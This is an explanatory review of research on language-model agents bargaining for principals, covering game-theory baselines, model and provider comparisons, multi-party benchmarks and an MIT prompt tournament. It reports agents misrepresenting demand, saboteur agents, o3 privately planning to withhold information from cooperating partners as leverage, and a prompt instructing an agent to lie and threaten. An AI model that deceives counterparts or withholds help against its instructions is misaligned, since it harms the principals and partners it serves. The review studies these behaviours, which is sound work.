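The solution is x = 93.75 and y = 15.63. The patient seller therefore gets $93.75 when proposing first and still gets $84.37 when the buyer proposes first. *Information Bargaining* (2025) gives the general result. If the first proposer has discount factor δ₁ and the other player has δ₂, the proposer's share is (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂), and the players agree in the first round. When both discount factors are 0.9, the proposer gets 52.6%.

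More patient human buyers also got lower prices in a 2020 analysis of over 25 million eBay negotiations, which Bergemann and colleagues cite.

Private information complicates the calculation, because a high-demand shop might pretend to have low demand. It would then buy only 40 units, but it would almost certainly sell them all and earn $239 more than the seller expects. If the shop's share of the surplus is s, it earns 2,161s by being honest and 961s + 239 by pretending, so pretending pays only if s is below about 20%. An impatient buyer facing a patient seller gets only 15.6% even when it makes the first offer, so it would gain by pretending. In that case, a shop that really has low demand can prove it by ordering slightly fewer than 40 units, so that a high-demand shop would no longer gain by pretending.

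Feng, Lai and Lu derived the rational solution for games the seller opens in 2015, and Liang and Xu derived a corresponding one for games the buyer opens. When a rational buyer opens, the two sides agree immediately. A rational seller opens with an offer that a high-demand buyer accepts and a low-demand buyer rejects, and the seller then accepts the low-demand buyer's counteroffer in round two. Averaged over the four combinations of opener and demand level, agreement takes 1.25 rounds.

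### Stronger models waste less

The models reached agreement in 98.9% of the main negotiations and captured 95.4% of the best possible surplus before discounting. They took 2.98 rounds on average. The tiers compare as follows:

| | Deals closed | Rounds | Efficiency | Efficiency after discounting | Losing deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% | 0.6% |
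| Baseline | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% | 19.2% |
| Rational players | 100.0% | 1.25 | 100.0% | 96.4% | 0.0% |

Before discounting, the flagship models lost surplus only through slightly wrong quantities. Baseline models lost about 9% of the surplus: 4.1 percentage points from wrong quantities, 3.2 from failed negotiations and 1.7 from losing deals.

Losing deals made up 19.2% of the baseline agreements but reduced joint surplus only slightly, because a bad payment mostly moves money from one principal to the other. In one case, a low-demand buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units, saying this left "a small profit margin". Its expected revenue was $2,161, so it lost $239, but the quantity maximized joint surplus. Efficiency scores therefore hide losses that would matter a great deal to the firm that bears them.

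The split within the baseline tier between models with and without step-by-step reasoning is even sharper for losing deals than for efficiency:

| Model | Tier | Rounds | Efficiency | Losing deals | Buyer's share in self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Flagship | 2.68 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Flagship | 3.31 | 99.8% | 0.0% | 54% |
| Qwen3-Max | Flagship | 3.75 | 98.7% | 0.0% | 91% |
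| GPT-5-mini | Mid-tier | 2.43 | 94.0% | 0.0% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Mid-tier | 3.11 | 99.1% | 0.0% | 51% |
| Qwen3-32B | Mid-tier | 3.26 | 96.1% | 1.7% | 67% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Baseline | 3.40 | 84.6% | 36.2% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Baseline | 2.45 | 98.7% | 2.9% | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Baseline | 2.48 | 89.8% | 20.0% | 53% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, the two models without such reasoning, account for nearly all the losing deals. As in the haggling over consumer goods, the weakest models harmed their own principals the most. In 79% of the losing deals, the buyer paid more than its expected revenue. Buyers have a harder calculation because they must estimate sales under uncertain demand, while sellers only have to multiply the quantity by $30.

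Size also seems to matter, but less than the model's generation. Within the Qwen3 family, the rate of losing deals fell from 5.4% with 14 billion parameters to 1.7% with 32 billion and zero with the larger Qwen3-Max. The older Qwen2.5-14B, the same size as the smallest of these, signed losing deals 20% of the time.

### Whether the flagships' lead survives delay

After discounting, the flagships capture 65.3% of the best possible surplus and the baseline models 65.4%, so the flagships' lead of 8 percentage points disappears. The nine models lost between 21% and 34% of the best possible surplus to delay alone, depending on the patience settings.

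How quickly a model settles explains the discounted results better than its tier does. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a baseline model that settles quickly, captured 79.3%, and GPT-5.2, the fastest flagship, captured 76.9%. Qwen3-Max was almost perfectly efficient before discounting but came last with 50.8% because it took the most rounds.

Some of the delay comes from poor opening offers. Sellers who opened proposed 60.5 units on average, close to halfway between the quantities that suit the two kinds of shop. A rational seller would have opened with an offer that tested for high demand. But negotiations were just as long when the buyer opened, usually with about the right quantity. In those cases, the two sides spent the extra rounds haggling over the payment.

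For most firms, however, flagships would probably keep their lead. When both sides have a discount factor of 0.9, flagships take about one round more than baseline models but capture 99.2% of the surplus, compared with 89.1% for baseline models. At these averages, the two tiers break even when each round costs about 10% of the profit. A round normally costs far less, and the cost could approach 10% only if something other than the agents slowed the talks, such as a manager approving every counteroffer on an urgent order.

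When Liang and Xu removed all mention of discounting from the instructions, the average negotiation lengthened from 3.39 to 4.02 rounds, with no significant change in efficiency. Raising GPT-5.2's reasoning effort from low to high shortened the average negotiation from 2.95 to 2.53 rounds and increased discounted efficiency from 70.7% to 78.5%. It did not significantly change efficiency before discounting or the buyer's share.

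### Within one family, the stronger model takes more

To see who gains from a better model, Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini in both roles. These are average profits before discounting:

| Seller | Buyer | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | $777 | $655 | $1,432 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5-mini | $931 | $562 | $1,493 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 | $680 | $824 | $1,504 |
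| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | $926 | $607 | $1,534 |

GPT-5.2 earned $931 selling to GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5-mini earned $680 selling to GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 also earned more as a buyer, $824 compared with $562 for GPT-5-mini.

The first three rows also show that when one firm upgrades its model, the total rises, but the upgraded firm gains more than the increase and the other firm loses. If two firms both use GPT-5-mini and the seller switches to GPT-5.2, the total rises by $61, the seller gains $154 and the buyer loses $93. If the buyer switches instead, the total rises by $72, the buyer gains $169 and the seller loses $97. The increase in the total is less certain than the transfer from the other firm to the upgraded one. Liang and Xu found no significant difference in efficiency between mixed pairs and same-model pairs, but they grouped the GPT-5-mini pairs with the GPT-5.2 pairs.

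GPT-5.2 also held out longer as a seller than GPT-5-mini did (2.46 rounds compared with 2.03), so it gained some of its extra profit by delaying agreement.

### Across providers, the pattern breaks down

The self-play averages for buyers (40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's) left open whether Qwen is a strong buyer or a weak seller. Pairing the three flagships with one another helps to settle this. The table shows the buyer's share of the surplus before discounting, with self-play on the diagonal:

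| | GPT-5.2 buys | Gemini 3 Pro buys | Qwen3-Max buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 sells | 38% | 54% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro sells | 43% | 54% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Max sells | 66% | 79% | 91% |

Qwen3-Max was a strong buyer but a weak seller. Against each seller in the table, it took a larger share of the surplus than the other two buyers did. But every buyer did best against Qwen3-Max, which kept an average of only 27% when selling to the other two models. Liang and Xu describe Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest of the three, partly because it took the highest average share as a buyer in cross-play, 67% compared with 60% for Qwen3-Max. That comparison favors Gemini because cross-play includes its purchases from Qwen3-Max but excludes Qwen3-Max's purchases from itself.

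Across both roles, though, Gemini 3 Pro did best, with an average cross-play share of 57%, compared with 49% for GPT-5.2 and 44% for Qwen3-Max. Qwen3-Max did well as a buyer but was slower to reach a deal. Its purchases from the other two models took between 4.1 and 4.7 rounds, compared with between 2.2 and 3.8 when GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro bought from other providers' models.

The offers and reasoning in the transcripts may explain these differences. Gemini 3 Pro opened by claiming between 82% and 92% of the surplus, while GPT-5.2 reasoned about fair splits and covering its costs. As a seller, Qwen3-Max usually just added a margin to its production cost, which ignores how much the product is worth to the buyer. This pricing also reduced the total surplus. Efficiency was 92% when Qwen3-Max sold to GPT-5.2 and 94% when it sold to Gemini 3 Pro, but at least 98% in every other cross-provider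 pairing.

Liang and Xu conclude that a model's provider is a more reliable predictor of who gains than its capability. They contrast this with Project Deal, Anthropic's staff marketplace, where stronger agents got better prices. But the agents there were all Claude models, so that result agrees with Liang and Xu's finding within OpenAI's family of models.

The conclusion about providers has weaker support. Each of the three flagships is its provider's best model in the study, but they may not be equally capable, and Liang and Xu do not rank them on any general benchmark. If Qwen3-Max was the weakest overall, that could also explain its low average share. Overall capability does not easily explain, however, why the same model was the best buyer and the worst seller. A better test would pair a mid-tier model from one provider with a flagship from another, which the study did not do.

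Results also vary widely within each provider. Among the Qwen models, the buyer's share in self-play runs from 53% to 91%, a wider gap than the 30 points between the OpenAI and Qwen averages. OpenAI's average also depended on the prices in the game. When Liang and Xu doubled the retail price to $120, the average buyer's share for OpenAI's models rose from 40% to 53%, so they no longer favored sellers on average. Most of the increase came from GPT-4o-mini, where the buyer's share rose from 40% to 67%.

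Conversation was not the main cause of the differences between providers. When agents could exchange only numbers, Qwen3-Max buyers' share in self-play stayed at 91%, and GPT-5.2 buyers' share barely changed. Some other models' shares changed more. GPT-5-mini buyers' share rose from 42% to 51%, which suggests that GPT-5-mini sellers had been using language to their advantage.

### What the 90% for patience means

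Patience had a larger effect on shares than any other setting Liang and Xu varied in the main test, although the models responded to it less than rational players would:

| Buyer's patience | Seller's patience | Buyer's share, rational players | Buyer's share, models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 51% | 52% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 25% | 51% |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 13% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 91% | 71% |

The models' splits moved in the direction theory predicts but stayed closer to even. Lowering the buyer's patience from 0.9 to 0.7 should have halved its share, but it had almost no effect. Patience mattered only when one side had the extreme value of 0.4. As a result, impatient principals get more than theory predicts, and patient ones get less.

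Liang and Xu report that patience, the model's tier, the shop's demand and who opens together explain only 15.4% of the variation in the buyer's share. Patience accounts for 90% of that explained variation (13.8 of the 15.4 points) and tier for 8%.

The analysis leaves out one of those causes, the provider. The published averages for all completed self-play deals imply that provider alone explains about 13% of the total variation, patience about 10% and the individual model about 20%. Patience explains less here than in Liang and Xu's analysis because they excluded losing deals. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as patience, and the 90% figure is not evidence against this.

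A firm can write any discount factor into its agent's instructions, whatever its real cost of delay. Liang and Xu tested three prompted values while keeping the other side's at 0.9. If the firm's true factor was also 0.9, all nine models did best on average as sellers when the prompt stated it truthfully. As buyers, five did better when the prompt understated the firm's patience. GPT-4o-mini gained $278 per negotiation this way and GPT-5-mini gained $234. If the true factor was 0.7, seven models earned more as sellers when the prompt exaggerated it to 0.9.

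These gains may be hard to get in practice. Liang and Xu picked the best of three settings after seeing the results, which makes the gains look larger than a firm could expect in advance. More importantly, both agents always received the same two discount factors. When the seller exaggerated its patience, the buyer was given the same false number, whereas in a real negotiation the seller would first have to convince the buyer of it.

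The buyers showed the same weak grasp of patience when they tried to hide their demand. Liang and Xu had Claude Haiku 4.5 label each buyer's messages and private reasoning. High-demand buyers pretended to have low demand in an average of 13.8% of their turns. They did so most often when both sides were patient (17.8%) and least often when the buyer was impatient and the seller patient (9.2%), although in theory the incentive to pretend is strongest in that case. The more capable flagship buyers misrepresented their demand more often than baseline buyers (11.1% of turns compared with 4.5%), but they did not choose the right moments to do it.

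### Provider and capability in 38 other games

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) reports a much broader comparison of 25 models from seven developers on 38 standard games, including auctions, coordination problems, trust games and simple bargaining games.

The models behaved similarly in games that reward competition or coordination. Their coordination rates ranged from 62% to 85%, and their competitiveness scores from 0.28 to 0.38. They differed much more in cooperation games such as the prisoner's dilemma. In the standard version, two players get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, but if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Across ten cooperation games, cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6.

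Affonso concludes that provider predicts cooperation better than size, reasoning ability or generation. The evidence is mixed:

| Provider | Models | Average cooperation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 6 | 60% | 39% | 72% |
| Google | 6 | 35% | 8% | 57% |
| OpenAI | 8 | 30% | 2% | 54% |

Anthropic's models stand out, but Google's and OpenAI's have similar averages and nearly identical ranges. Provider accounts for only a little over a third of the variation in cooperation rates among these 20 models. Affonso's supporting table lists averages and ranges by provider, but not by size, reasoning or generation.

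Cooperation often varied more between model generations than between providers. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 39% with GPT-4.1 Mini and 6% with GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8% with Gemini 2.0 to 29% with 2.5 and 57% with 3. The larger models follow these trends less closely. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, about as much as GPT-4o Mini, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated 36% of the time, down from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro.

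Capability may also matter among models from the same provider. Anthropic's four larger models cooperated about 70% of the time, and its two small Haiku models about 40%. Some of that gap could come from the test setup. The nine frontier models played only against fixed strategies, once per combination, while the 16 cheaper models also played one another, and a model that responds to its opponent will cooperate less in a pool with many defectors.

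Cooperation in these games is also a poor predictor of how models bargain. In Affonso's bargaining games, the models demanded 32% to 51% of the available amount, with no clear link to how often they cooperated elsewhere. There may still be a weak link, because Affonso also reports that Anthropic's cooperative models demanded 32% to 41% in one of those games and that OpenAI's newest models demanded more.

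The study therefore gives only partial support to Liang and Xu. It confirms that models of similar competence can behave very differently, but it does not show that these differences are stable traits of each provider. The similar scores for competitive play also don't extend to haggling, where recent models in TERMS-Bench took between 52% and 69% of the surplus from the same scripted opponent. A firm that chose a vendor for its bargaining style would have to retest the vendor's model after every update, in the role and at the prices the firm expects.

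## Negotiation among three or more agents

In a two-party negotiation, neither side can make a deal without the other, but a larger group can sometimes agree over one member's objection, and two members can make a deal at the expense of a third. Researchers have mostly studied groups in which every agent runs on the same model. In those groups, more capable models usually produce more value, with some striking exceptions. There is little evidence on how a weaker model fares in a group with stronger ones.

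### Six parties plan a building project

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom exercise about a large building project. The six parties include the company proposing the project, a funder, an environmental group and a labor union. They must settle five issues, such as the location and the amount of funding. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

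Every party has a secret score for each option and a secret minimum for the whole deal. Suppose the union's minimum is 50 points, and the five options in a proposed deal are worth 20, 15, 0, 10 and 10 points to it. The total is 55, so the union is better off with the deal. The same options might give the environmental group only 30 points.

The proposer opens with its favorite deal. The agents then take 24 turns in random order, each seeing only the last six messages. After that, the proposer names a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimums of at least five of the six parties, including the proposer and the funder, who both have a veto. In the base game, 55 of the 720 possible deals would pass, and 12 satisfy all six parties. If the final deal fails, each party gets its outside option, which usually equals its minimum.

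With GPT-4 in all six roles, 81% of games ended in a passing deal, compared with 20% for GPT-3.5. Only 33% of GPT-4's games ended in a deal that satisfied all six parties. Another 48% ended in a deal that was a loss for one party, which the benchmark also counts as a success.

GPT-4's success rate also depended heavily on its instructions, ranging from 15% to 81% across the six versions Abdelnabi and colleagues tried. The versions differed in the steps the agents had to work through privately before speaking. The researchers then tested newer models, such as Llama 3 70B, with the version that had worked best for GPT-4.

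Other runs mixed GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents. The success rate fell from 81% with all GPT-4 agents to 50% when GPT-3.5 played only the proposer, and to 62% when it played the proposer's allies. GPT-3.5 agents could also score lower than GPT-4 agents in the same roles. However, a GPT-3.5 proposer reached a passing deal far more often with GPT-4 partners (50%) than with copies of itself (20%). Stronger partners therefore probably helped the weaker model's principal, whose veto protected it from a losing deal.

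### Greedy agents and saboteurs

In some versions, one or more agents were told to be greedy, meaning to maximize their own score while still seeking a deal. In others, one agent was a saboteur that earned more from a failed negotiation than from any deal. The saboteur was told to isolate one party by pushing for terms that it would oppose and others might support. The saboteur either chose its victim or was assigned one.

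With GPT-4, every variant reduced the success rate. Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games*, repeated the test with two other models. The table shows the percentage of games that ended in a passing deal:

| Behavior | GPT-4 (original) | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81% | 55% | 85% |
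| Greedy environmental group | 57% | 80% | 95% |
| Two greedy allies of the proposer | 65% | 95% | 75% |
| Greedy proposer | 27% | 45% | 50% |
| All greedy | 26% | 50% | 15% |
| Saboteur chooses a victim | 63% | 90% | 85% |
| Saboteur with an assigned victim | 58% | 70% | 85% |

Pollo and colleagues say they confirmed the original finding that greedy and hostile agents hurt the group, but their results support only part of it. Greedy agents got more, and assigned victims got less. But GPT-4o mini's groups reached a deal more often when they included a saboteur, and Qwen's did so equally often with or without one. The agreement rate fell for all three models only when the proposer was greedy or the whole group was, and GPT-4o mini's drop was small enough to be chance. The proposer matters most because it alone writes the final deal.

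### Why the scores do not rank models

Pollo and colleagues ran 14 models on the base game, 20 times each. The best two were reasoning models, versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 model. They reached passing deals in 95% and 90% of games, so the base game no longer separates strong models. Pollo and colleagues then ran three of the other models on the remaining games. The last column is a simple program without a language model:

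| Game | GPT-4 (original) | Qwen2.5-72B | Mistral-Small | GPT-4o mini | Simple program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 81% | 85% | 80% | 55% | 63% |
| Game 1 | 65% | 80% | 25% | 35% | 79% |
| Game 2 | 70% | 30% | 40% | 15% | 68% |
| Game 3 | 86% | 80% | 0% | 55% | 83% |

Mistral-Small nearly matched Qwen in the base game, beat it in game 2 and failed every time in game 3. The number of passing deals is almost the same in all four games, so it cannot explain why a game is hard for one model and easy for another. This is the main reason Pollo and colleagues doubt that the benchmark can rank models objectively.

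They also tested 16 versions of the instructions on two models. Qwen2.5-72B beat GPT-4o mini with all of them, but its lead ranged from 20 to 85 percentage points. The ranking of these two models is therefore fairly secure, but the size of the gap depends too much on the instructions to mean much. In a second reproduction, *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o mini succeeded in 80% of 10 base games, compared with 55% of 20 in Pollo and colleagues' study. With so few games, chance alone could produce that difference.

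A deeper problem is that an agent can do well without negotiating. In the simple program, each party switches issues in the current deal to its own favorite option, one at a time and in random order, until the deal meets its minimum, and then passes the deal on. The parties never discuss anything or guess what the others want, yet they did better than most of the language models in the table.

García and colleagues had the proposer work alone. It saw only the public description of the game and had to guess what the other parties, such as an environmental league, would accept. In many versions, this lone agent did about as well as six agents negotiating. This is possible because a program decides the final vote by comparing the deal with each party's minimum, so the other five agents can affect the result only by persuading the proposer.

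Pollo and colleagues also added three measures of how good the deals were for the group: the sum of the parties' scores, the lowest score, and the product of the scores. For three parties, scores of 60, 60 and 60 have the same sum as 90, 60 and 30, but the lowest score falls from 60 to 30 and the product from 216,000 to 162,000. The sum fell during negotiations between copies of Phi-3.5-mini, a weak model, and rose with a stronger one. The other two measures followed a similar pattern, which Pollo and colleagues take as a sign that the models were not sacrificing one party to the rest. That conclusion seems too generous, because in the base game Qwen2.5-72B reached a passing deal 17 times out of 20, and all of those deals left at least one party below its minimum.

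Finally, the games are less varied than they look, because all five are about construction projects, as are ten new ones that Pollo and colleagues generated with the original instructions. The original software also broadcast an agent's private notes to everyone if the agent left out a formatting tag, which put weaker models at a disadvantage unrelated to bargaining.

### Three players trade colored chips

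*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT, directly compares people and models in a simpler game. Each of three players starts with ten chips of every color. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, and each player has a private value between 10 cents and a dollar for a chip of each other color.

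Each player makes three proposals, such as four green chips for five blue ones. The other two players accept or reject at the same time, and if both accept, the computer picks one of them at random. The players cannot talk.

Qian and colleagues calculated the largest possible joint surplus by finding the allocation of chips with the highest total value among those that leave nobody worse off than at the start. Suppose there are only green and blue chips, and the three players value a blue chip at 20, 60 and 90 cents respectively. Each blue chip that moves to the third player adds 70 cents of surplus if it comes from the first player and 30 cents if it comes from the second. But the third player has only ten green chips to trade. The third player must give at least four of them for the first player's ten blue chips, and can get at most five of the second player's blue chips for the remaining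 six. The maximum surplus is therefore 10 × $0.70 + 5 × $0.30 = $8.50. Real players would struggle to reach it because they don't know one another's values.

The researchers recruited 216 people, who could keep what they earned, and replayed the same starting positions with language models and with a specially written program. The program is Bayesian, meaning that it assigns probabilities to the other players' values and updates them after each response. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain and accepts any trade that benefits it. These are the results with three colors:

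| Players | Efficiency | Proposer's average gain per accepted trade | Chips given per chip received (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 59% | $1.21 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 62% | $0.44 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | $0.33 | 1.5 |
| Bayesian program | 80% | $3.17 | 0.9 |

Humans and GPT-4o reached almost the same efficiency, and the difference could be due to chance, but they traded very differently. People tended to offer one chip for one chip, which looks fair, and kept a decent profit. GPT-4o offered more chips than it asked for, and other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. It sometimes proposed trades that would lose it money, against its instructions.

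The totals can match because Qian and colleagues never put different kinds of player in the same group. When a GPT-4o agent gives too much away, another GPT-4o agent receives it, so the group's total doesn't fall. In a mixed group, humans or the Bayesian program could receive that surplus instead.

GPT-4o's readiness to trade also had a drawback within the group, because it often committed chips early and then could not take better offers. In an example from the study, a player swapped nine red chips for nine blue ones and gained $1.80. The next offer was a ten-for-ten swap worth $2.00, but the player had only one red chip left.

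The Bayesian program led partly because it played against copies of itself. It assumes that other players will accept any trade that benefits them, which was always true of the copies. People often reject trades they consider unfair, so the program might do worse against them.

This study provides little evidence about how capability affects bargaining, because both main language models date from 2024. Qian and colleagues also tested two newer but smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini, which earned less than GPT-4o. About 90% of their offers were to trade one chip for one chip.

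### Ten copies that can help one another for free

The chip traders had a reason to hold back, because a better price for one meant a worse price for another. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that conflict. Each of ten copies of one model holds different pieces of information and always has two tasks, which require four pieces each. An agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks. Sending costs nothing, and the sender keeps a copy. The instructions tell every agent to maximize the group's total revenue.

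The best strategy is for each agent to request everything it needs, send whatever others request and submit tasks immediately. A task then takes two rounds, one to collect the pieces and one to submit. Over 20 rounds, ten agents with two tasks each should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A program that followed this strategy averaged 204 tasks, which is the optimum in the results below.

A model could do poorly because it is unable to do the work or unwilling to help. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. When software requested every missing piece, the models only had to send what others needed, so a poor result suggests they were unwilling to help. When software answered every request, the models only had to ask for the right pieces and submit their tasks, so a poor result suggests they were unable to do the work.

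| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the optimum, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. When software answered its requests, o3 reached 95%, so it could do the work, but its private reasoning suggests it was unwilling to. In 39% of its notes, o3 planned to withhold information or use it as leverage, and in one it called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 never wrote such notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, sent information readily but was bad at collecting it and finishing tasks.

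However, the test may not isolate unwillingness. Automating the requests should make the game easier, yet o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini from 39% to 19%. In the normal game, o3-mini had answered 95% of requests. Yadav and colleagues count the whole shortfall as a failure to cooperate, but a model that helps when its partners ask and not when software asks on their behalf may be reacting to the number or form of the requests.

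One remedy, a bonus for each piece sent worth a tenth of a task, nearly tripled o3's output. Another, spelling out the best strategy, raised o3's output by 83% and doubled GPT-5-mini's without changing the incentives. At least some of the apparent unwillingness may therefore have come from misreading what the instructions required.

Across the eight models, the correlation between performance and rating on Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) was 0.16. Eight models are too few to establish Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that capability does not predict cooperation. By a standard calculation, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the relationship could be strong in either direction. Running each model five times made its score more precise but did not add models to the comparison.

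The gap between o3 and o3-mini is too large to be due to chance, so a more capable model can be a worse partner. But the two Gemini models show the reverse, with Pro at 79% and Flash at 31%. Affonso's cooperation games gave similarly mixed results across model generations. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a more capable model will help its partners, even when helping doesn't hurt its own results.

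### TradeWar and SidConArena

Two benchmarks from 2026 put larger groups of agents into simulated economies, where they both create value and compete for it. In *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026), six fictional countries negotiate tariffs and each supplier's share of their imports. Software then limits deliveries to what exporters can produce and updates the economies over five simulated years. Each country's score out of 100 combines growth, unemployment, inflation, trade balance, and import and export targets.

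The import shares show how a deal between two parties can hurt a third. Suppose a country buys 40% of its cobalt from A, 40% from B and 20% from C, and then promises A 70%. The rules divide the remaining 30% in proportion to the old shares, so B falls to 20% and C to 10%, and both lose half their sales without having taken part in the negotiation.

TradeWar compares designs for language-model agents that all run on GPT-4o-mini, so it cannot show whether stronger models raise the total. In each game, one design controls three countries and a rival design controls the other three. A basic agent reached agreement in 75% of negotiations and scored 57.1. TACTIC, which adds memory, planning and profiles of its opponents, reached agreement in 85% and scored 68.8. Over 20 consecutive games, TACTIC's score rose from 58.2 to 73.2, while a version that did not carry lessons over between games reached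 65.2.

The five agent designs tested by Kong and colleagues rank in the same order by agreement rate and by economic results, although Kong and colleagues argue that the first is a poor guide to the second because some deals are impossible to carry out and others deliver little. Each score covers only the three countries that the design controls, so TACTIC's gains may have come partly at the expense of the other three.

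Feng, Chen and He (2026) compare models in *SidConArena*, which adapts the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Players own machines that turn some resources into more valuable ones, but they lack the right inputs, so trading lets everyone produce more. They also bid against one another for colonies and technologies that benefit them later.

When one model played every seat, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned the most and GPT-4o-mini earned much less. No model could gain at another's expense in these games, so the result is evidence that stronger models can raise a group's total. GLM-4.7 was an exception, doing badly despite being a recent model. The stronger models' higher earnings also might not come from better bargaining, because a model that plans its production and investments well would earn more from the same trades.

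Feng and colleagues found the bargaining itself rather passive. In one game, an agent held a scarce resource that several players wanted, and it accepted the first reasonable offer without asking for more. They describe this as a failure to capture surplus. The seller certainly got a smaller share than it could have, but the group's total fell only if another buyer could have made better use of the resource. In another game, GPT-4o-mini traded three units of industry for one ship, although one unit of each was worth the same under the rules.

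Feng and colleagues then ran 20 games with different models in different seats. The strong models generally remained competitive, although the ranking differed somewhat from the self-play ranking. With so few games and unequal starting positions, small differences mean little. The researchers report these games only as Elo ratings, in which one model's gain is always another's loss, so it is unclear from the ratings whether the weaker players earned more or less than they would have without a stronger model in the game.

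## The MIT tournament of negotiation prompts

The MIT AI Negotiation Competition, held in February 2025, varied the instructions given to a single model, unlike most of the benchmarks above, which vary the model. Michelle Vaccaro, Jared Curhan and colleagues invited people to write instructions (a prompt) for a negotiating agent, then had the agents bargain with one another. The entrants came from over 40 countries, and their agents conducted more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release announcing the study's publication in the journal PNAS.

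The competition shows how much an agent's results depend on its instructions. Because every agent used the same model, the results can't tell us whether more capable models bargain better.

### One model and 197 prompts

Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The organizers chose it partly because a thousand negotiations over a chair cost about 39 cents, compared with $4.89 for the larger GPT-4o. They also reduced the randomness of the agents' output so that the agents would follow their prompts closely.

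Of the 278 entrants, 31% reported considerable or extensive negotiating experience. Each wrote a single prompt that had to work in any role. In a preliminary round, 254 agents haggled over a used table. After seeing their agents' results, 197 people entered the final round, which had three scenarios: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. The two contracts had several terms, so the sides could trade concessions.

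Each agent faced every other agent in every scenario. The published totals imply that each pair met twice per scenario, presumably so that each agent could play both roles.

In the chair negotiation, a store would sell the buyer a similar chair for $120 and would buy the seller's chair for $40. The joint surplus is therefore $80, and any price between $40 and $120 is better for both sides than no deal.

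The organizers measured three main outcomes, and also counted how many messages each negotiation took:

- Value claimed is the agent's own gain. In the price scenarios it is the number of dollars by which the deal beats the agent's outside option, and a failed negotiation counts as zero. In the contracts it is the agent's points, and each side gets 500 if the talks fail.
- Value created is the sum of both sides' points in the contracts.
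- Counterpart satisfaction comes from a questionnaire that the opposing agent fills in about the fairness of the talks, the result and the relationship.

The Program on Negotiation, a consortium of Harvard, MIT and Tufts, describes value claiming as the "proportion of resources captured", but the tournament's score for it is an average gain that includes failed negotiations. An agent can therefore raise its score by closing more deals as well as by taking a larger share of each one.

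### Warmth, dominance and the three outcomes

To study bargaining style, the organizers had GPT-4.5 rate every prompt from 0 to 100, separately for warmth and dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and an interest in the other side's needs. Dominance meant firmness and pressing one's own interests. One researcher rated a fifth of the prompts by hand, and these ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's (0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 is perfect).

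A prompt could score high on both warmth and dominance. "Therapist 2.0", which scored 95 and 85, instructed its agent to build rapport and then use whatever it learned to get a better deal. "The Art of the Deal", which scored 0 and 100, instructed its agent to lie, threaten and attack.

The organizers then fitted an equation to each outcome:

outcome = a + b × warmth + c × dominance + error

The table gives b and c for the agent's own gain, first over all negotiations and then over closed deals only. Each figure is the change that goes with one extra point on the 100-point scale. The figures in italics could easily be due to chance.

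| Scenario | Warmth, all | Warmth, closed deals | Dominance, all | Dominance, closed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$0.12 | −$0.12 | *−$0.02* | *+$0.01* |
| Chair | +$0.06 | *−$0.02* | +$0.06 | +$0.08 |
| Employment contract | +2.23 points | −0.66 points | *+0.52 points* | +0.56 points |
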